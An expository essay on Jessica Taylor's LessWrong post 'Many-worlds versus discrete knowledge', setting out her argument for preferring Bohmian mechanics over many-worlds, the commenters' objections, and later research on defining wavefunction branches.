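# Jessica Taylor's "Many-worlds versus discrete knowledge" and the interpretation of quantum mechanics

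## The post and the physics it assumes

"Many-worlds versus discrete knowledge" is a short essay by Jessica Taylor that compares interpretations of quantum mechanics, which are rival accounts of what the theory describes. Taylor formerly worked on AI alignment theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay appeared on August 13, 2020, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, philosophy and AI, with a link to her blog. In the many-worlds interpretation, reality consists only of a wave function, and every possible result of a measurement occurs. Taylor objected that this leaves unclear what a measurement result is a fact about. She therefore preferred the Bohm interpretation, which adds to the wave function one true arrangement of all the particles.

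Taylor opened the post by describing herself as an expert in mathematics and philosophy but not in quantum mechanics, and she called her conclusions "very much tentative". Her doubts about many-worlds had earlier left her undecided between it and Copenhagen, the oldest of the three interpretations. She now ranked Bohm's interpretation clearly above both, but allowed that a much better one might exist.

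This ranking contradicted the best-known writing on the subject at LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had defended many-worlds in a series of essays from 2008 that became part of the site's core reading. In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* he wrote that many-worlds "wins outright given our current state of evidence". He argued that experiments confirm the quantum laws for photons, atoms and molecules, and that the simplest guess is that the same laws hold for cats and people. On this argument, the other worlds follow from those laws and need no separate postulate.

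Yudkowsky also argued from relativity. Two photons with linked polarizations can be sent light-years apart and measured at angles that differ by 20°. Each result at the far end starts with a probability of 50%. If the near measurement has only one real result, the probability of a matching result at the far end shifts at once from 50% to 11.6%. John Bell's 1964 theorem rules out the explanation that the photons had fixed results from the start. So if measurements have single results, some influence has to travel faster than light. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew of no reason why many-worlds should yield the probabilities that experimenters observe.

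### Configurations, amplitudes and the Born rule

Suppose a photon meets a half-silvered mirror. One path from the mirror leads through a detector, which lights a lamp when a photon crosses it, and the other path misses the detector. A configuration is one arrangement of all the particles in a system, here the photon and the detector's particles. Specifying a configuration takes three numbers per particle, so configuration space, the set of all possible configurations, has 3N dimensions for N particles. At some points in that space the photon has crossed the detector and the lamp is lit, and at others the photon has gone past the detector and the lamp is dark, but no point includes both outcomes.

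The wave function, written ψ, gives each configuration a complex number, its amplitude. A complex number has a size and also a phase, which one can picture as the angle of a clock hand. The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, turns amplitudes into predictions: the probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude. For the photon after the mirror, one might have

$$\psi = 0.6\,\psi_{\text{through}} + 0.8\,\psi_{\text{past}}$$

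where the first term covers configurations with the photon on the detector's path and the second covers configurations with the photon on the other path. Physicists call such a sum a superposition. The Born rule gives a probability of 0.36 that the lamp will light and 0.64 that it will not.

Wallace (2025), in *The minimalism of many worlds*, explains why those numbers can't be read as plain ignorance about which path the photon took. Suppose the two paths meet again, with detectors A and B after the meeting point. With either path blocked, A and B each fire half the time. If every photon took one path or the other and was unaffected by whether the other path was open, opening both would also give half and half. But the experimenter can tune the apparatus so that A fires every time, or never, because the phases of the two terms combine. Something about the path not taken therefore affects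 the result, and any interpretation has to account for that.

### How a superposed photon makes a superposed detector

Between measurements, everyone agrees, the wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation:

$$i\hbar\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial t} = H\psi$$

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H stands for the energy of the system, including the forces among its parts. The equation's important property for Taylor's purposes is its linearity. If one starting state evolves into X and another into Y, a weighted sum of the two starting states evolves into the same weighted sum of X and Y.

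Now apply this to the detector, writing D for its part of the wave function. A detector that works must do two things. When the photon comes through, the lamp goes from dark to lit, and when the photon goes past, the lamp stays dark:

$$\psi_{\text{through}}\,D_{\text{dark}} \rightarrow \psi_{\text{through}}\,D_{\text{lit}} \qquad \psi_{\text{past}}\,D_{\text{dark}} \rightarrow \psi_{\text{past}}\,D_{\text{dark}}$$

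Linearity then settles what happens to a photon in a superposition:

$$(0.6\,\psi_{\text{through}} + 0.8\,\psi_{\text{past}})\,D_{\text{dark}} \rightarrow 0.6\,\psi_{\text{through}}\,D_{\text{lit}} + 0.8\,\psi_{\text{past}}\,D_{\text{dark}}$$

The detector is now part of the superposition. An experimenter who looks at the lamp is also made of atoms, so the same reasoning gives a sum of two terms, one in which she sees the lamp lit and one in which she sees it dark. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* compares this final state to a double-exposure photograph.

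But experimenters report one result. If the wave function completely describes the photon, detector and experimenter, nothing in the last line above marks one of the two terms as what happened. This is the measurement problem. Textbooks avoid it by adding a second rule, collapse, under which the wave function jumps to one of its terms at a measurement, with probabilities given by the Born rule. But a measurement is an interaction among atoms like any other, and it is hard to see why it should have its own law.

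The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* recounts that Erwin Schrödinger was already uneasy about his wave function in 1935 because it spread over visible things, not because it was abstract. The wave function of a particle from a decaying atom reaches a whole luminescent screen at once, yet the screen lights up at one spot. Taylor's objection is related, though she framed it in terms of what an observer can know.

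### What each interpretation adds or leaves out

"Copenhagen" covers a loose group of views. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg never fully agreed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Copenhagen Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, neither of them used the name, which came from Bohr's opponents. Broadly, their followers treat the wave function as a tool for prediction, not a description of the photon. In their view, detectors and lamps exist, and physicists describe them in everyday classical terms. Bohr thought a microscopic world exists too, but nobody can form a picture of it. A measurement has one result, and the theory gives its probability. In the version Wallace calls the "lab view", collapse is only the experimenter revising what she knows.

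Copenhagen has definite results from the start, but it requires a boundary between the classical detector and the quantum photon. Nobody has found a principled place to draw that boundary, since detectors are also made of quantum particles. Wallace adds a practical objection, which seems to me the stronger one, that modern detectors work by quantum principles, so the people who build them need a quantum account of measurement anyway.

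[Correction: the garbled last sentence above should read "Wallace adds a practical complaint: modern detectors themselves work by quantum principles, so the people who build them need a quantum account of measurement anyway."]

Many-worlds, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, keeps the Schrödinger equation and drops collapse, so the two-term sum literally describes the photon, the detector and the experimenter. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, present this as quantum theory with no additions to the physics. Most of its current defenders regard the worlds as patterns in the wave function, called branches, rather than as basic ingredients. Branches evolve almost independently once decoherence, the effect of contact with the surroundings, has suppressed the interference between them. At a measurement, the lamp lights in one branch and stays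 dark in another, and each branch contains an experimenter who sees a single result. Blackshaw and Franklin report that, among surveyed physicists, many-worlds is by a wide margin the most popular interpretation that treats quantum theory as a description of reality. They also call its account of probability strongly contested, since it is unclear what a probability of 0.36 means when both results occur.

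The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026) divides the view into a mathematical theory of the evolving wave function and a prescription that connects the wave function to people's experiences. The notion of a "world" belongs to the prescription, and is a term that people define rather than an exact mathematical object. The entry defends many-worlds, but it grants that the Schrödinger equation alone does not explain why people experience definite results, and that Bohm's mathematics goes further toward explaining this. Taylor criticized a similar gap. The entry argues that the prescription only has to be accurate enough for all practical purposes.

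Louis de Broglie found the Bohm interpretation in 1927 and David Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. On this view there is a wave function, which always obeys the Schrödinger equation, and there is also one true configuration, the actual positions Q₁, …, Q_N of the particles. A second law, the guiding equation, moves them. For particles without spin it reads

$$\frac{d\mathbf{Q}_k}{dt} = \frac{\hbar}{m_k}\,\operatorname{Im}\!\left(\frac{\nabla_k\psi}{\psi}\right)\Bigg|_{(\mathbf{Q}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{Q}_N)}$$

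The left side is the velocity of particle k, and m_k is its mass. The gradient ∇_kψ measures how the wave function changes as the position of that particle alone changes. Dividing by ψ makes this a relative change, and taking the imaginary part (Im) keeps the change in phase and discards the change in magnitude. A particle therefore moves in the direction where the phase increases fastest, and the faster the phase increases, the faster the particle moves. For a simple wave ψ = e^{ikx}, the ratio is ik and the velocity is ħk/m, the usual quantum value.

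At a measurement, the wave function becomes the same two-term sum as in many-worlds, but the true configuration of the particles lies in the region of only one term. The lamp is made of particles with definite positions, so it is either lit or dark. The other term still exists but has almost no further influence on how the particles move. Physicists call these positions "hidden variables", which Bell thought absurd because they are the part of the theory where one finds the visible world.

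Bohm's theory also reproduces the Born rule, assuming that the starting configuration is random, with probabilities given by the squared magnitude of ψ. The guiding equation ensures that the probabilities follow this rule at all later times, so ordinary experiments cannot distinguish Bohm's theory from standard quantum theory. Chance in Bohm's theory reflects ignorance of where the particles began.

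Taylor's use of a photon is a small problem, because the guiding equation divides by mass, which a photon lacks, and belongs to a theory that leaves out relativity. Replacing the photon with an electron fixes the example without changing her argument. Yudkowsky's point about using the same laws at every scale is a weak objection to Bohm, whose followers never suspend the Schrödinger equation, although they do add a law. His argument from relativity is a more serious objection, because each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at the same instant, however distant, and relativity doesn't define a unique shared instant for distant places.

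### "Here" and "now"

Taylor used a term from the philosophy of language, "indexical", to describe the difference between Bohm and many-worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* defines an indexical as, roughly, an expression whose reference can shift from context to context. "Here" refers to Lima when a speaker in Lima uses it and to Lagos when a speaker in Lagos does. "Now" refers to a different moment each time someone says it. The rule for using each word stays the same as the place or moment changes.

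Philosophers extend the idea from words to information. A hiker may have a perfect map of a mountain range and still not know where on it she is standing. She lacks indexical information, which no further detail about the mountains will supply. In many-worlds, "this branch" works much as "here" does on the map. The wave function includes both the branch with the lit lamp and the branch with the dark one, and an observer locates herself in one of them. Taylor read the Bohm interpretation as making the observer's location part of the physics, because the true configuration fixes which world is actual.

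## The argument from discrete knowledge

Taylor began with two claims that she thought hard to hold together. One is that reality at bottom consists only of a wave function, which obeys the Schrödinger equation. The other is that people know some discrete facts. By discrete knowledge she meant knowledge that some nontrivial proposition is definitely true, for example that a certain lamp lit up. Logic deals in propositions of this kind, and so does a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Her argument has five premises:

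1. People know some discrete facts. Otherwise quantum mechanics has no evidence behind it, since its evidence consists of the results of experiments.
2. Facts are facts about something.
3. If only the wave function is fundamental, the facts that people know are facts about the wave function.
4. "A photon passed through the apparatus" is true or false of a configuration. It is not true or false of a function that assigns an amplitude to every configuration.
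5. Some wave functions give more amplitude than others to configurations with a photon in the apparatus, but this does not turn the sentence into a fact about the wave function.

If all five hold, then in a world that contains only a wave function, a measurement result has nothing to be a fact about. Taylor called this a "tension" between her two opening claims, which is weaker than a contradiction.

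The Bohm interpretation avoids the argument because it denies that only the wave function is fundamental. In this interpretation, the photon's passage is a fact about the configuration-history, the path that the true configuration takes over time. Taylor argued that the theory already contains this history, so it doesn't have to be added.

### Two wave functions and one detection

Suppose a physicist owns two partly silvered mirrors and has forgotten which one is in her apparatus. With mirror A, the final wave function has a squared amplitude of 0.8 on configurations in which the detector fires. With mirror B the figure is 0.1:

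$$\psi_A = \sqrt{0.8}\,\psi_{\text{fired}} + \sqrt{0.2}\,\psi_{\text{silent}} \qquad \psi_B = \sqrt{0.1}\,\psi_{\text{fired}} + \sqrt{0.9}\,\psi_{\text{silent}}$$

She runs the experiment once and the detector fires. Both wave functions contain a term in which that happens, so her observation refutes neither.

She might try a threshold, and take "the detector fired" to mean that more than half of the squared amplitude lies on configurations in which it fired. The sentence would then state a fact about the wave function, but not whether the detector fired. With mirror B, the detector fires in about a tenth of runs, and the threshold rule would class every one of those runs as silent. This is the reason for premise 5.

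The Born rule does better. If the chance of seeing the detector fire is 0.8 with mirror A and 0.1 with mirror B, then one firing favors A by 8 to 1. Starting from even odds, she should be about 89% confident that mirror A is in place. If the detector fires in eight of ten runs, the odds in favor of A rise to 8⁸ × (2/9)², or roughly 830,000 to 1.

In many-worlds, though, these odds depend on a postulate that links amplitude to what an observer should expect to see. After ten runs, both wave functions contain all 1,024 possible sequences of results. If she gave each sequence equal weight, every sequence would be as likely with one mirror as with the other, and no amount of data would move her from even odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* notes that weighting branches by counting them would have been consistent. Everett arrived at squared amplitude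 by imposing several conditions on the weights, but this gave him only a measure of which branches are typical. To get the usual predictions, an observer must also assume that her own records will be typical by that measure, which the entry considers a significant addition to the theory.

Defenders of many-worlds have tried to derive the link. In *Essay Review*, Bacciagaluppi and Ismael (2015) describe David Wallace's attempt, which starts from constraints on how a rational person would bet if she knew every result would occur. On his account, experimenters who update on their data come to favor many-worlds in branches whose combined squared amplitude is close to 1. The encyclopedia entry treats those constraints as further assumptions too.

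Bohm's theory has the same problem. It yields a probability of 0.8 only because it assumes that starting configurations are randomly distributed, according to what March calls the "quantum equilibrium" distribution in *Many worlds or one*. Without that assumption, a Bohmian physicist whose detector fires can't tell which mirror she has, because each wave function allows some starting configurations that make the detector fire.

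She does learn something definite, however. March uses Bayes' theorem to show that a result rules out every starting configuration that would have led to a different one. The starting configuration must also have varied across the ten runs, because otherwise the detector would have fired every time or never. So the 8-to-1 calculation gives no reason to prefer Bohm. The advantage Taylor claimed for him is that "the detector fired" is true or false of the particles before anyone brings in probabilities.

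### Evidence without certainty

A commenter objected to premise 1, writing that rational agents need not assign a probability of 100% to anything. If nobody is ever certain that the detector fired, perhaps nobody has discrete knowledge in Taylor's sense, and the argument has no starting point.

Taylor replied that the wording would have to change but the problem would stay. One can replace "discrete knowledge" with "discrete factual evidence", because a Bayesian with 99% confidence is still 99% confident of some event. The mirrors bear her out. Suppose the physicist glimpsed the detector through a dirty window and is only 95% sure that it fired. The usual method for uncertain evidence, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the two conclusions she would have reached if she had been sure:

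$$0.95 \times \tfrac{8}{9} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{2}{11} \approx 0.85$$

Her confidence in mirror A is now 85% instead of 89%. But the 95% is still the probability of the claim that the detector fired, and one can still ask what makes that claim true.

The commenter's side could still, in principle, treat an experience as unreliable information about the wave function itself, with no discrete event in between. An experience would then shift the physicist's probabilities for ψ_A and ψ_B. But something has to determine how large the shift should be, and the only known way to get it right is to ask how probable a firing is under each wave function. The objection about certainty therefore doesn't answer the question Taylor ended with, which is how a Bayesian's observation that a detector has registered a photon is evidence about the wave function.

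### Tables, cats and bridge laws

A commenter raised a deeper objection to premises 3 and 4, noting that people treat tables and chairs as discrete things without requiring that they be made of discrete stuff. By the same reasoning, a continuous wave function could explain a discrete observation.

Taylor replied that the commenter then needed a theory of how the continuous state determines the discrete one. Mathematically, this is a function that takes the physical state and returns "true" or "false". Such a function is easy to imagine for tables. Given the positions of all the molecules in a room, it returns "true" if enough of them form the shape of a table. Some cases are doubtful, such as a half-burned table, but most are clear.

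The photon case is harder. After the half-silvered mirror, the state has a squared amplitude of 0.36 on a lit lamp and 0.64 on a dark one. If the function returns "lit", it is wrong about the experimenter who sees a dark lamp, and if it returns "dark", it is wrong about the one who sees a lit lamp. The problem is that the state contains both answers, which would be just as awkward if amplitudes came only in whole numbers, so continuity has little to do with it.

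The commenter responded that Taylor had in effect repeated Schrödinger's argument about the cat. Schrödinger imagined a cat in a box with a device that kills it if an atom decays, so the wave function ends up with a living-cat term and a dead-cat term. On the commenter's reading, Schrödinger reasoned that there must be some function from the physical state to whether the cat is alive, so if quantum mechanics provides none, it is incomplete. The commenter thought Schrödinger was simply wrong, because his belief that the cat is always definitely alive or dead can be explained but need not be true. Taylor replied that she was asking only for a function to observations, not one to the state of the whole world, because a theory without a function to observations does not explain what anybody observes.

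The function need not return a single answer, and insisting that it does assumes that measurements have single results, which many-worlds denies. It is easy to write down a function that returns a weighted list, with "lit" at 0.36 and "dark" at 0.64, but the experimenter did not observe a list.

Elsewhere in the comments, Taylor said that many-worlds lacks a "bridge law", a rule that pairs physical states with observations. She thought the most straightforward way to specify one was to adopt the Bohm interpretation.

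Bohm's theory may also need a bridge law. The philosopher Tim Maudlin considered this question in a 2007 talk, which became *Can the world be only wavefunction?* (Maudlin 2010). In the discussion after the talk, a participant argued that every theory needs such rules (*Transcript discussion Maudlin* 2007). Even the state of four classical particles is a single point in a twelve-dimensional space, and nobody can tell that the particles form a tetrahedron without knowing which three coordinates belong to which particle.

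The reply, evidently Maudlin's, was that some theories need far less help than others. A Bohmian describes particles moving in space, and listeners recognize that this could be the world they live in. They need no special rule to see that a room contains five tables if its particles lie in five table-shaped clusters, and none if they form a uniform dust. Maudlin was not troubled that a table is mostly empty space, so he could have accepted the LessWrong commenter's remark about tables and still denied that it helps many-worlds.

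Another participant doubted that quantum mechanics had created a new kind of problem, since the atoms of seventeenth-century philosophy had no colors, smells or warmth, and philosophers had to work hard to explain these with a theory that left them out. The reply was that physics had never explained warmth, but had always connected to evidence through the motions of things like planets and cannonballs. On Maudlin's view, a theory of the wave function alone has lost that connection.

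His doubt goes deeper than Taylor's. The physicist Adrian Kent, who commented on the talk, distinguished two possible meanings of "only the wave function." It could mean a bare vector in an abstract space, or it could include the rest of the quantum formalism, which lets one write the state as a function over configurations. Kent thought the second a respectable starting point, and Taylor assumes it in premise 4, accepting that each point in configuration space stands for an arrangement of particles. According to another speaker, de Broglie refused to accept even this in 1927, when he asked Schrödinger what a wave function on configuration space could mean if there were no configurations.

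### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Philosophers have also developed the idea behind premise 1, that a theory of measurements should allow for some measurement results. Barrett (1996), in *Empirical Adequacy and the Availability of Reliable Records in Quantum Mechanics*, argues that judging a theory against experience requires access to reliable records of past results. Some versions of quantum mechanics don't provide such records, and his first example is the standard theory with collapse removed.

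The Stanford entry on Everett describes how the failure comes about if we keep the textbook rule that a system has a property only if its entire state is one with that property. Under this rule, an experimenter who has measured a particle in a superposition is in a state that is neither "saw up" nor "saw down". If asked whether she got a definite result, she would answer yes in the "up" term and yes in the "down" term, so by linearity she answers yes in their sum. She sincerely reports a definite result although she got none. If this theory were true, the same illusion would affect every laboratory notebook that supported quantum mechanics, and nobody could have evidence for the theory.

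This supports premise 1 but does not refute many-worlds. The illusion arises because the rule about properties applies to the whole state. A defender of many-worlds applies the rule within each branch, where the experimenter does have a record.

Barrett's second example comes closer. John Bell read Everett as offering no fact about which present branch continues which past one. On that reading, a notebook might list eight firings in ten runs without recording anything, because nothing connects the page with any earlier firings. Wallace (2002), in *Everett and Structure*, answers that the connection exists but is approximate. A later object continues an earlier one if the earlier one largely caused it and a series of gradual changes links the two. We require no more than this for ordinary objects, such as tigers and notebooks, to persist over time.

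Barrett's third example is awkward for Taylor because it is Bohm's theory. Barrett holds that it satisfies the condition only for observers who record their results in a special way. Presumably the record has to be in the positions of particles, since Bohm added these to the wave function. Ink on paper would qualify, but a memory would not if different results changed only the wave function and left every particle in the same place.

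### Patterns in the wave function

In the same paper, Wallace mainly argues against an assumption close to premise 4, that the everyday world must either appear in a theory's basic equations or be an illusion. Tigers do not appear in the equations of any physical theory, but they are patterns in the things those equations describe. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Wallace counts such a pattern as real if theories that include it are useful for explanation and prediction. Someone who solved the equations for every molecule in a nature reserve would still not have explained why a tiger ate a deer.

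He then applies the test to Schrödinger's cat. To predict what the wave function will do in the hour after the measurement, we have to use what we know about cats twice, once for each term. In one term the cat probably goes on sleeping, and in the other it dies and begins to decompose. Each term therefore contains a cat, so the final state contains two cats rather than one in an impossible condition. The descriptions do not conflict, because they concern amplitude in widely separated regions of configuration space. *Many Worlds?* (2014), a review of the volume that contains Maudlin's chapter, compares them to two waves on the same water, one going north and the other west.

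If Wallace is right, premise 4 is false as it stands. "The lamp is lit" can mean that the amplitude in a certain region of configuration space forms a pattern that behaves like a lit lamp, which is a fact about the wave function. His later book supplies something like the function Taylor asked for. As Bacciagaluppi and Ismael explain, one theory realizes another if a fairly simple map takes histories that obey the first theory's laws to histories that obey the second's. Under decoherence, a quantum superposition realizes many classical histories in this sense.

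The patterns have blurred edges, so there is no exact moment at which one cat becomes two. Wallace (2011) says in *Decoherence and Ontology* that the question of how many branches exist has no answer. He argues that this does no harm, since the combined squared amplitude of all the branches with sunny weather tomorrow can still be 0.7 to a very good approximation. The figures of 0.8 and 0.1 for the two mirrors hold for the same reason. Glick and Le Bihan, in *Metaphysical Indeterminacy in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, go further and place the vagueness in people's descriptions, leaving reality itself precise. They offer two ways to do so, either reducing branches to the quantum state or eliminating them. Only the first helps much against Taylor's argument, because a measurement result can't be a fact about a branch if there are no branches.

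A skeptic might say that such patterns only simulate a world. Wallace answers that observation reveals only structure, so nobody could tell the difference by looking, though he notes that Maudlin disagrees. If structure is enough, Bohm's theory has a problem too, because its wave function contains the same cats and lamps in the regions where the particles are not. Wallace cites with approval the physicist David Deutsch's description of such theories as "parallel-universes theories in a state of chronic denial". Taylor would need to explain why only patterns made by the particles count as observers and their results.

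Even so, Wallace's translation leaves out what the experimenter learns. Before switching on the apparatus, she could have worked out that the final wave function would contain both a lit-lamp pattern and a dark-lamp pattern. When she sees the lamp lit, she learns something she could not have worked out. The same problem arises with the mirrors, since a pattern of a firing detector exists whichever mirror is in place, and its existence can't favor mirror A by 8 to 1. She seems to have learned which of the patterns she belongs to.

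## Whether a measurement result can be a fact about a branch

A commenter on Taylor's post defended many-worlds this way. In the commenter's example, a program runs two copies of you, one seeing a blue light and the other a green light. If you see blue, you know which part of the program you are in. The programmer doesn't need to add a variable marking the blue copy as real, because the color you see already distinguishes you from the other copy. In the same way, the commenter suggested, an observer who has worked out the laws learns from a measurement only where she is in the wave function.

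That condition matters because physicists work out the laws from measurements. Nothing in the program corresponds to amplitudes of different sizes, so it can't be used to determine how strongly a result should favor one wave function over another. The physicist with the forgotten mirror still needs the Born rule for that.

Taylor herself replied that the programmer has already separated the two copies, whereas the wave function is more like a fluid that moves through configuration space. She wrote that one needs more theory to speak of discrete branches that evolve over time. Given such a theory, she agreed that the knowledge is indexical. If physicists can find branches in the wave function and follow them through time, a photon's passage can be a fact about a branch, and her fourth premise loses its force.

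### Location tags

Another commenter, who claimed expertise in quantum mechanics but not in mathematics or philosophy, proposed that many facts carry a "location tag". For example, "The temperature is 29° here" is true of a particular place and time. Even "three quarks can bind together into a proton" may need a tag, since some physicists have proposed that there are other universes with different constants, and quarks could not bind this way in some of them. Under this proposal, a full report of a measurement would be that a photon passed through the apparatus in the speaker's branch.

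Taylor answered that many-worlds plus a location tag is the Bohm interpretation. Observers report several events in succession, so the theory needs a law for how the location changes from one event to the next, and Bohm's guiding equation is such a law.

The commenter disagreed, because a believer in many-worlds can add that the photon missed the apparatus in other branches, while a Bohmian has to deny it. The commenter was right about this. Someone who says "here" does not imply that other places are unreal, and in many-worlds every observer has an equal claim to the word, whereas Bohm's true configuration is the same for everybody. The commenter also thought that many-worlds already had the missing law in the Schrödinger equation, the decoherence that follows from it, and the postulate that observers find themselves in a branch with a probability proportional to its squared amplitude.

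The two interpretations also differ about distant events. Suppose an experimenter on Earth has just measured a photon and you are near Alpha Centauri, about four light-years away. On the commenter's account, the photon passed through the apparatus in some branches and not in others, and nothing yet determines which kind of branch you will find yourself in. That will be settled in about four years at the soonest, even if nobody sends you the result. A Bohmian thinks there is already a fact about whether the photon passed through. The delay on the commenter's account arises because decoherence starts in the detector and its immediate surroundings and travels outward no faster than light, as Arve (2025) explains in *Decoherence, Locality, and Why dBB Is Actually MWI* (the abbreviations stand for de Broglie–Bohm and the many-worlds interpretation).

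In *Physical probability in the Everett interpretation, and Bell inequalities*, Saunders (2026) uses the same feature to reconcile many-worlds with relativity. Under his locality condition, an action in one place cannot change the probability of an event too far away for light to reach it in time. A theory that meets such a condition must normally obey Bell's inequalities, which set limits on correlations. Quantum mechanics exceeds these limits. But Saunders's derivation of them assumes that the distant measurement has a unique result. Many-worlds drops that assumption, so it can exceed the limits and still be local in his sense.

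### A tag without a history

Taylor's remark about location tags is close to an argument John Bell made in *The measurement theory of Everett and de Broglie's pilot wave* (1976), that removing the arbitrary and inessential elements from Everett's theory leads back to de Broglie's. Bell also considered keeping the tag but leaving out the law of motion. In his 1981 version, quoted in *The Meaning of the Wave Function* (2016), one definite configuration exists at each instant, with probabilities given by the squared size of ψ, and nothing links the configurations at different times. The book takes this to mean that particles jump at random among all the possible configurations.

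On this reading of Everett, a notebook has no connection with earlier results. A lamp could be lit at noon and dark a second later, and nobody would notice, because notebooks and memories are part of the configuration and could change with it. *Typicality vs. probability in trajectory-based formulations of quantum mechanics* examines whether present memories are enough to explain why people perceive a definite past in such a universe, on an assumption it calls "very questionable".

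Adding a tag to many-worlds gives Bell's version of Everett, and turning that into Bohm's theory requires the guiding equation. Taylor acknowledged this when she called the evolution of locations the nontrivial part. Her demand for a history was reasonable, since an experimenter who reports eight firings in ten runs is reporting one. Many-worlds can provide a history without a true configuration if each branch continues a particular earlier branch.

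### When the cross-terms vanish

One reply to Taylor offered a definition of a branch. Let A be some quantity that an experimenter might measure. After the photon has met the half-silvered mirror and the detector, the average value of A is

$$\langle A\rangle = 0.36\,A_{\text{lit}} + 0.64\,A_{\text{dark}} + 0.96\,\operatorname{Re}(A_{\text{cross}})$$

The first two terms are what a lit lamp and a dark lamp would give separately, weighted by the Born rule. The third is the cross-term, which depends on both components and their relative phase and produces interference. The commenter proposed that when the cross-terms vanish for every relevant observable, the components are branches, and physicists can calculate the future of each as if the others did not exist. Relevant observables include anything that might come up in practice and exclude contrived quantities that vary wildly from point to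 point.

The cross-terms shrink because the surroundings react differently to a lit lamp and a dark one. Arve works through a simpler case, a gas particle that bounces off an object in a superposition of two positions A and B. The particle ends up in a slightly different state depending on the object's position. The overlap of those two states is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement could distinguish them perfectly. When many particles bounce off, the overlaps multiply:

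$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} |\langle\phi_A|\phi_B\rangle_i|$$

If 1,000 particles have bounced off the object and each pair of states overlaps by 0.9, no single particle carries much information about the object, but the product of the overlaps is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. This product multiplies the cross-term of any quantity that concerns the object alone. With ten particles the product would be 0.35, and a careful experimenter could still detect interference. As the commenter admitted, a branch does not begin at any particular number of particles, but an ordinary lamp exchanges energy with vastly more than 1,000.

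A measurement on the object and all 1,000 particles together could still reveal the phase, so the definition depends on which measurements are feasible. A table's edges also depend on how closely one looks, so if a critic objected that what exists should not depend on what people can build, the same objection would apply to tables.

Taylor replied that, to the extent that physicists can identify discrete branches in this way, "that solves the problem". She added that this was at the limit of her knowledge of quantum mechanics and that she would leave it for later research.

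### The search for a definition

A commenter pointed Taylor to the physicist Jess Riedel, who has been looking for a formal definition of a branch. The calculation above depends on a prior choice of which particles are the object and which are the surroundings. In *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, Riedel (2016) tried to do without that choice, assuming only that the system consists of parts at different places. He started from the observation that a lit lamp leaves traces in many places, such as the wiring, the light in the room and the brains of people nearby. He defines a record as a local quantity that matches a quantity in some separate region, so that measuring either one picks out the same component of the wave function.

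Many records alone are not enough to fix the branches. Riedel gave examples of states that contain any number of records of each of two incompatible quantities, though the two sets of records overlap in space in an elaborate way. He proved that if no two records of one quantity together overlap every record of another, all the recorded quantities are compatible and define a single set of branches. To guarantee this condition, he required at least three records of each quantity, confined to regions of limited size and a minimum distance apart. He had no explanation for the choice of distance, and he had not shown that the branches survive small errors in the records.

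Taylor and McCulloch's *Wavefunction branching* (2023) instead defines branches by counting elementary operations, each of which acts on one or two particles. (The first author is the physicist Jordan Taylor, not Jessica Taylor.) Two components of the wavefunction are good branches if it takes few operations to tell them apart and very many to make them interfere. For example, an experimenter can tell a lit lamp from a dark one by catching a handful of photons. Detecting interference between the two states would take roughly as many operations as swapping one for the other, including the state of every air molecule the light has disturbed. Taylor and McCulloch argue, from conjectures about how complexity grows, that the gap between these two operation counts almost always widens with time.

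Their definition can allow more than one way to divide the same state. They describe a particle entangled with a thoroughly scrambled environment. One can divide the state according to whether the particle is in state 0 or state 1, or according to two different states, each a mixture of 0 and 1. Both divisions satisfy the definition, and no finer division includes both. If lamps behaved like this, "the lamp is lit" would be true or false only relative to a choice of division, and Jessica Taylor's objection would apply again. But their example does not require the environment to hold redundant records, and Riedel expects a laboratory measurement to leave millions of them.

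When the journal *Quantum* published their paper in 2025, it also ran a commentary, Riedel (2025), *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, which compares it with a proposal by Don Weingarten. Weingarten chooses the division that minimizes

$$\sum_i |\psi_i|^2\left[C(\psi_i,\Omega)^2 - b\,\ln|\psi_i|^2\right]$$

where |ψᵢ|² is the weight of branch i and C measures how many operations it takes to build the branch from empty space, Ω. The first term favors simple branches, and the second penalizes dividing the state into many pieces. This gives an exact answer at every moment, once someone has chosen the constant b. Riedel worries that it is too exact, because decoherence builds up smoothly and Weingarten's rule has a sharp threshold.

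One of Riedel's criteria for a good definition is that branches should form a tree in time, which bears directly on what Taylor asked for. If the branches at noon evolve under the Schrödinger equation until one o'clock, each branch at one o'clock should overlap appreciably with only one of the evolved branches. Every branch then has one past and several futures. Riedel thinks his own 2016 branches probably fail this test, and there are only informal arguments that the two newer proposals pass it.

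A tree would link each branch to a single past, which Bell found missing from Everett. The statement that the detector fired in eight of ten runs would describe the path from the root of the tree to the speaker's branch. Unlike Bohm's theory, a tree does not fix which future will happen, but Taylor's argument needs only the link to the past, because evidence consists of past records.

Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system*, showed such histories in a simulation of a closed system of 100 two-state particles. The particles' combined spin acted as the visible object, and their detailed arrangement as its surroundings. Each branch was a sequence of directions of the combined spin over five time steps. The particles' arrangement recorded the sequence, and the overlap between two records fell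 exponentially with the distance between their sequences. Different histories therefore stopped interfering, even though the system had no outside environment.

The model is a favorable case because every particle interacts with every other, the form of the interactions keeps the object separate from its surroundings, and the physicists chose the visible quantity. They say a general framework is a goal for later work. The branches also lack sharp boundaries, since nearly identical sequences leave nearly identical records. This is not necessarily a problem for Taylor, who wanted discrete results more than discrete branches. As Riedel notes, each result of an experiment corresponds to a group of branches, and the groups do not overlap.

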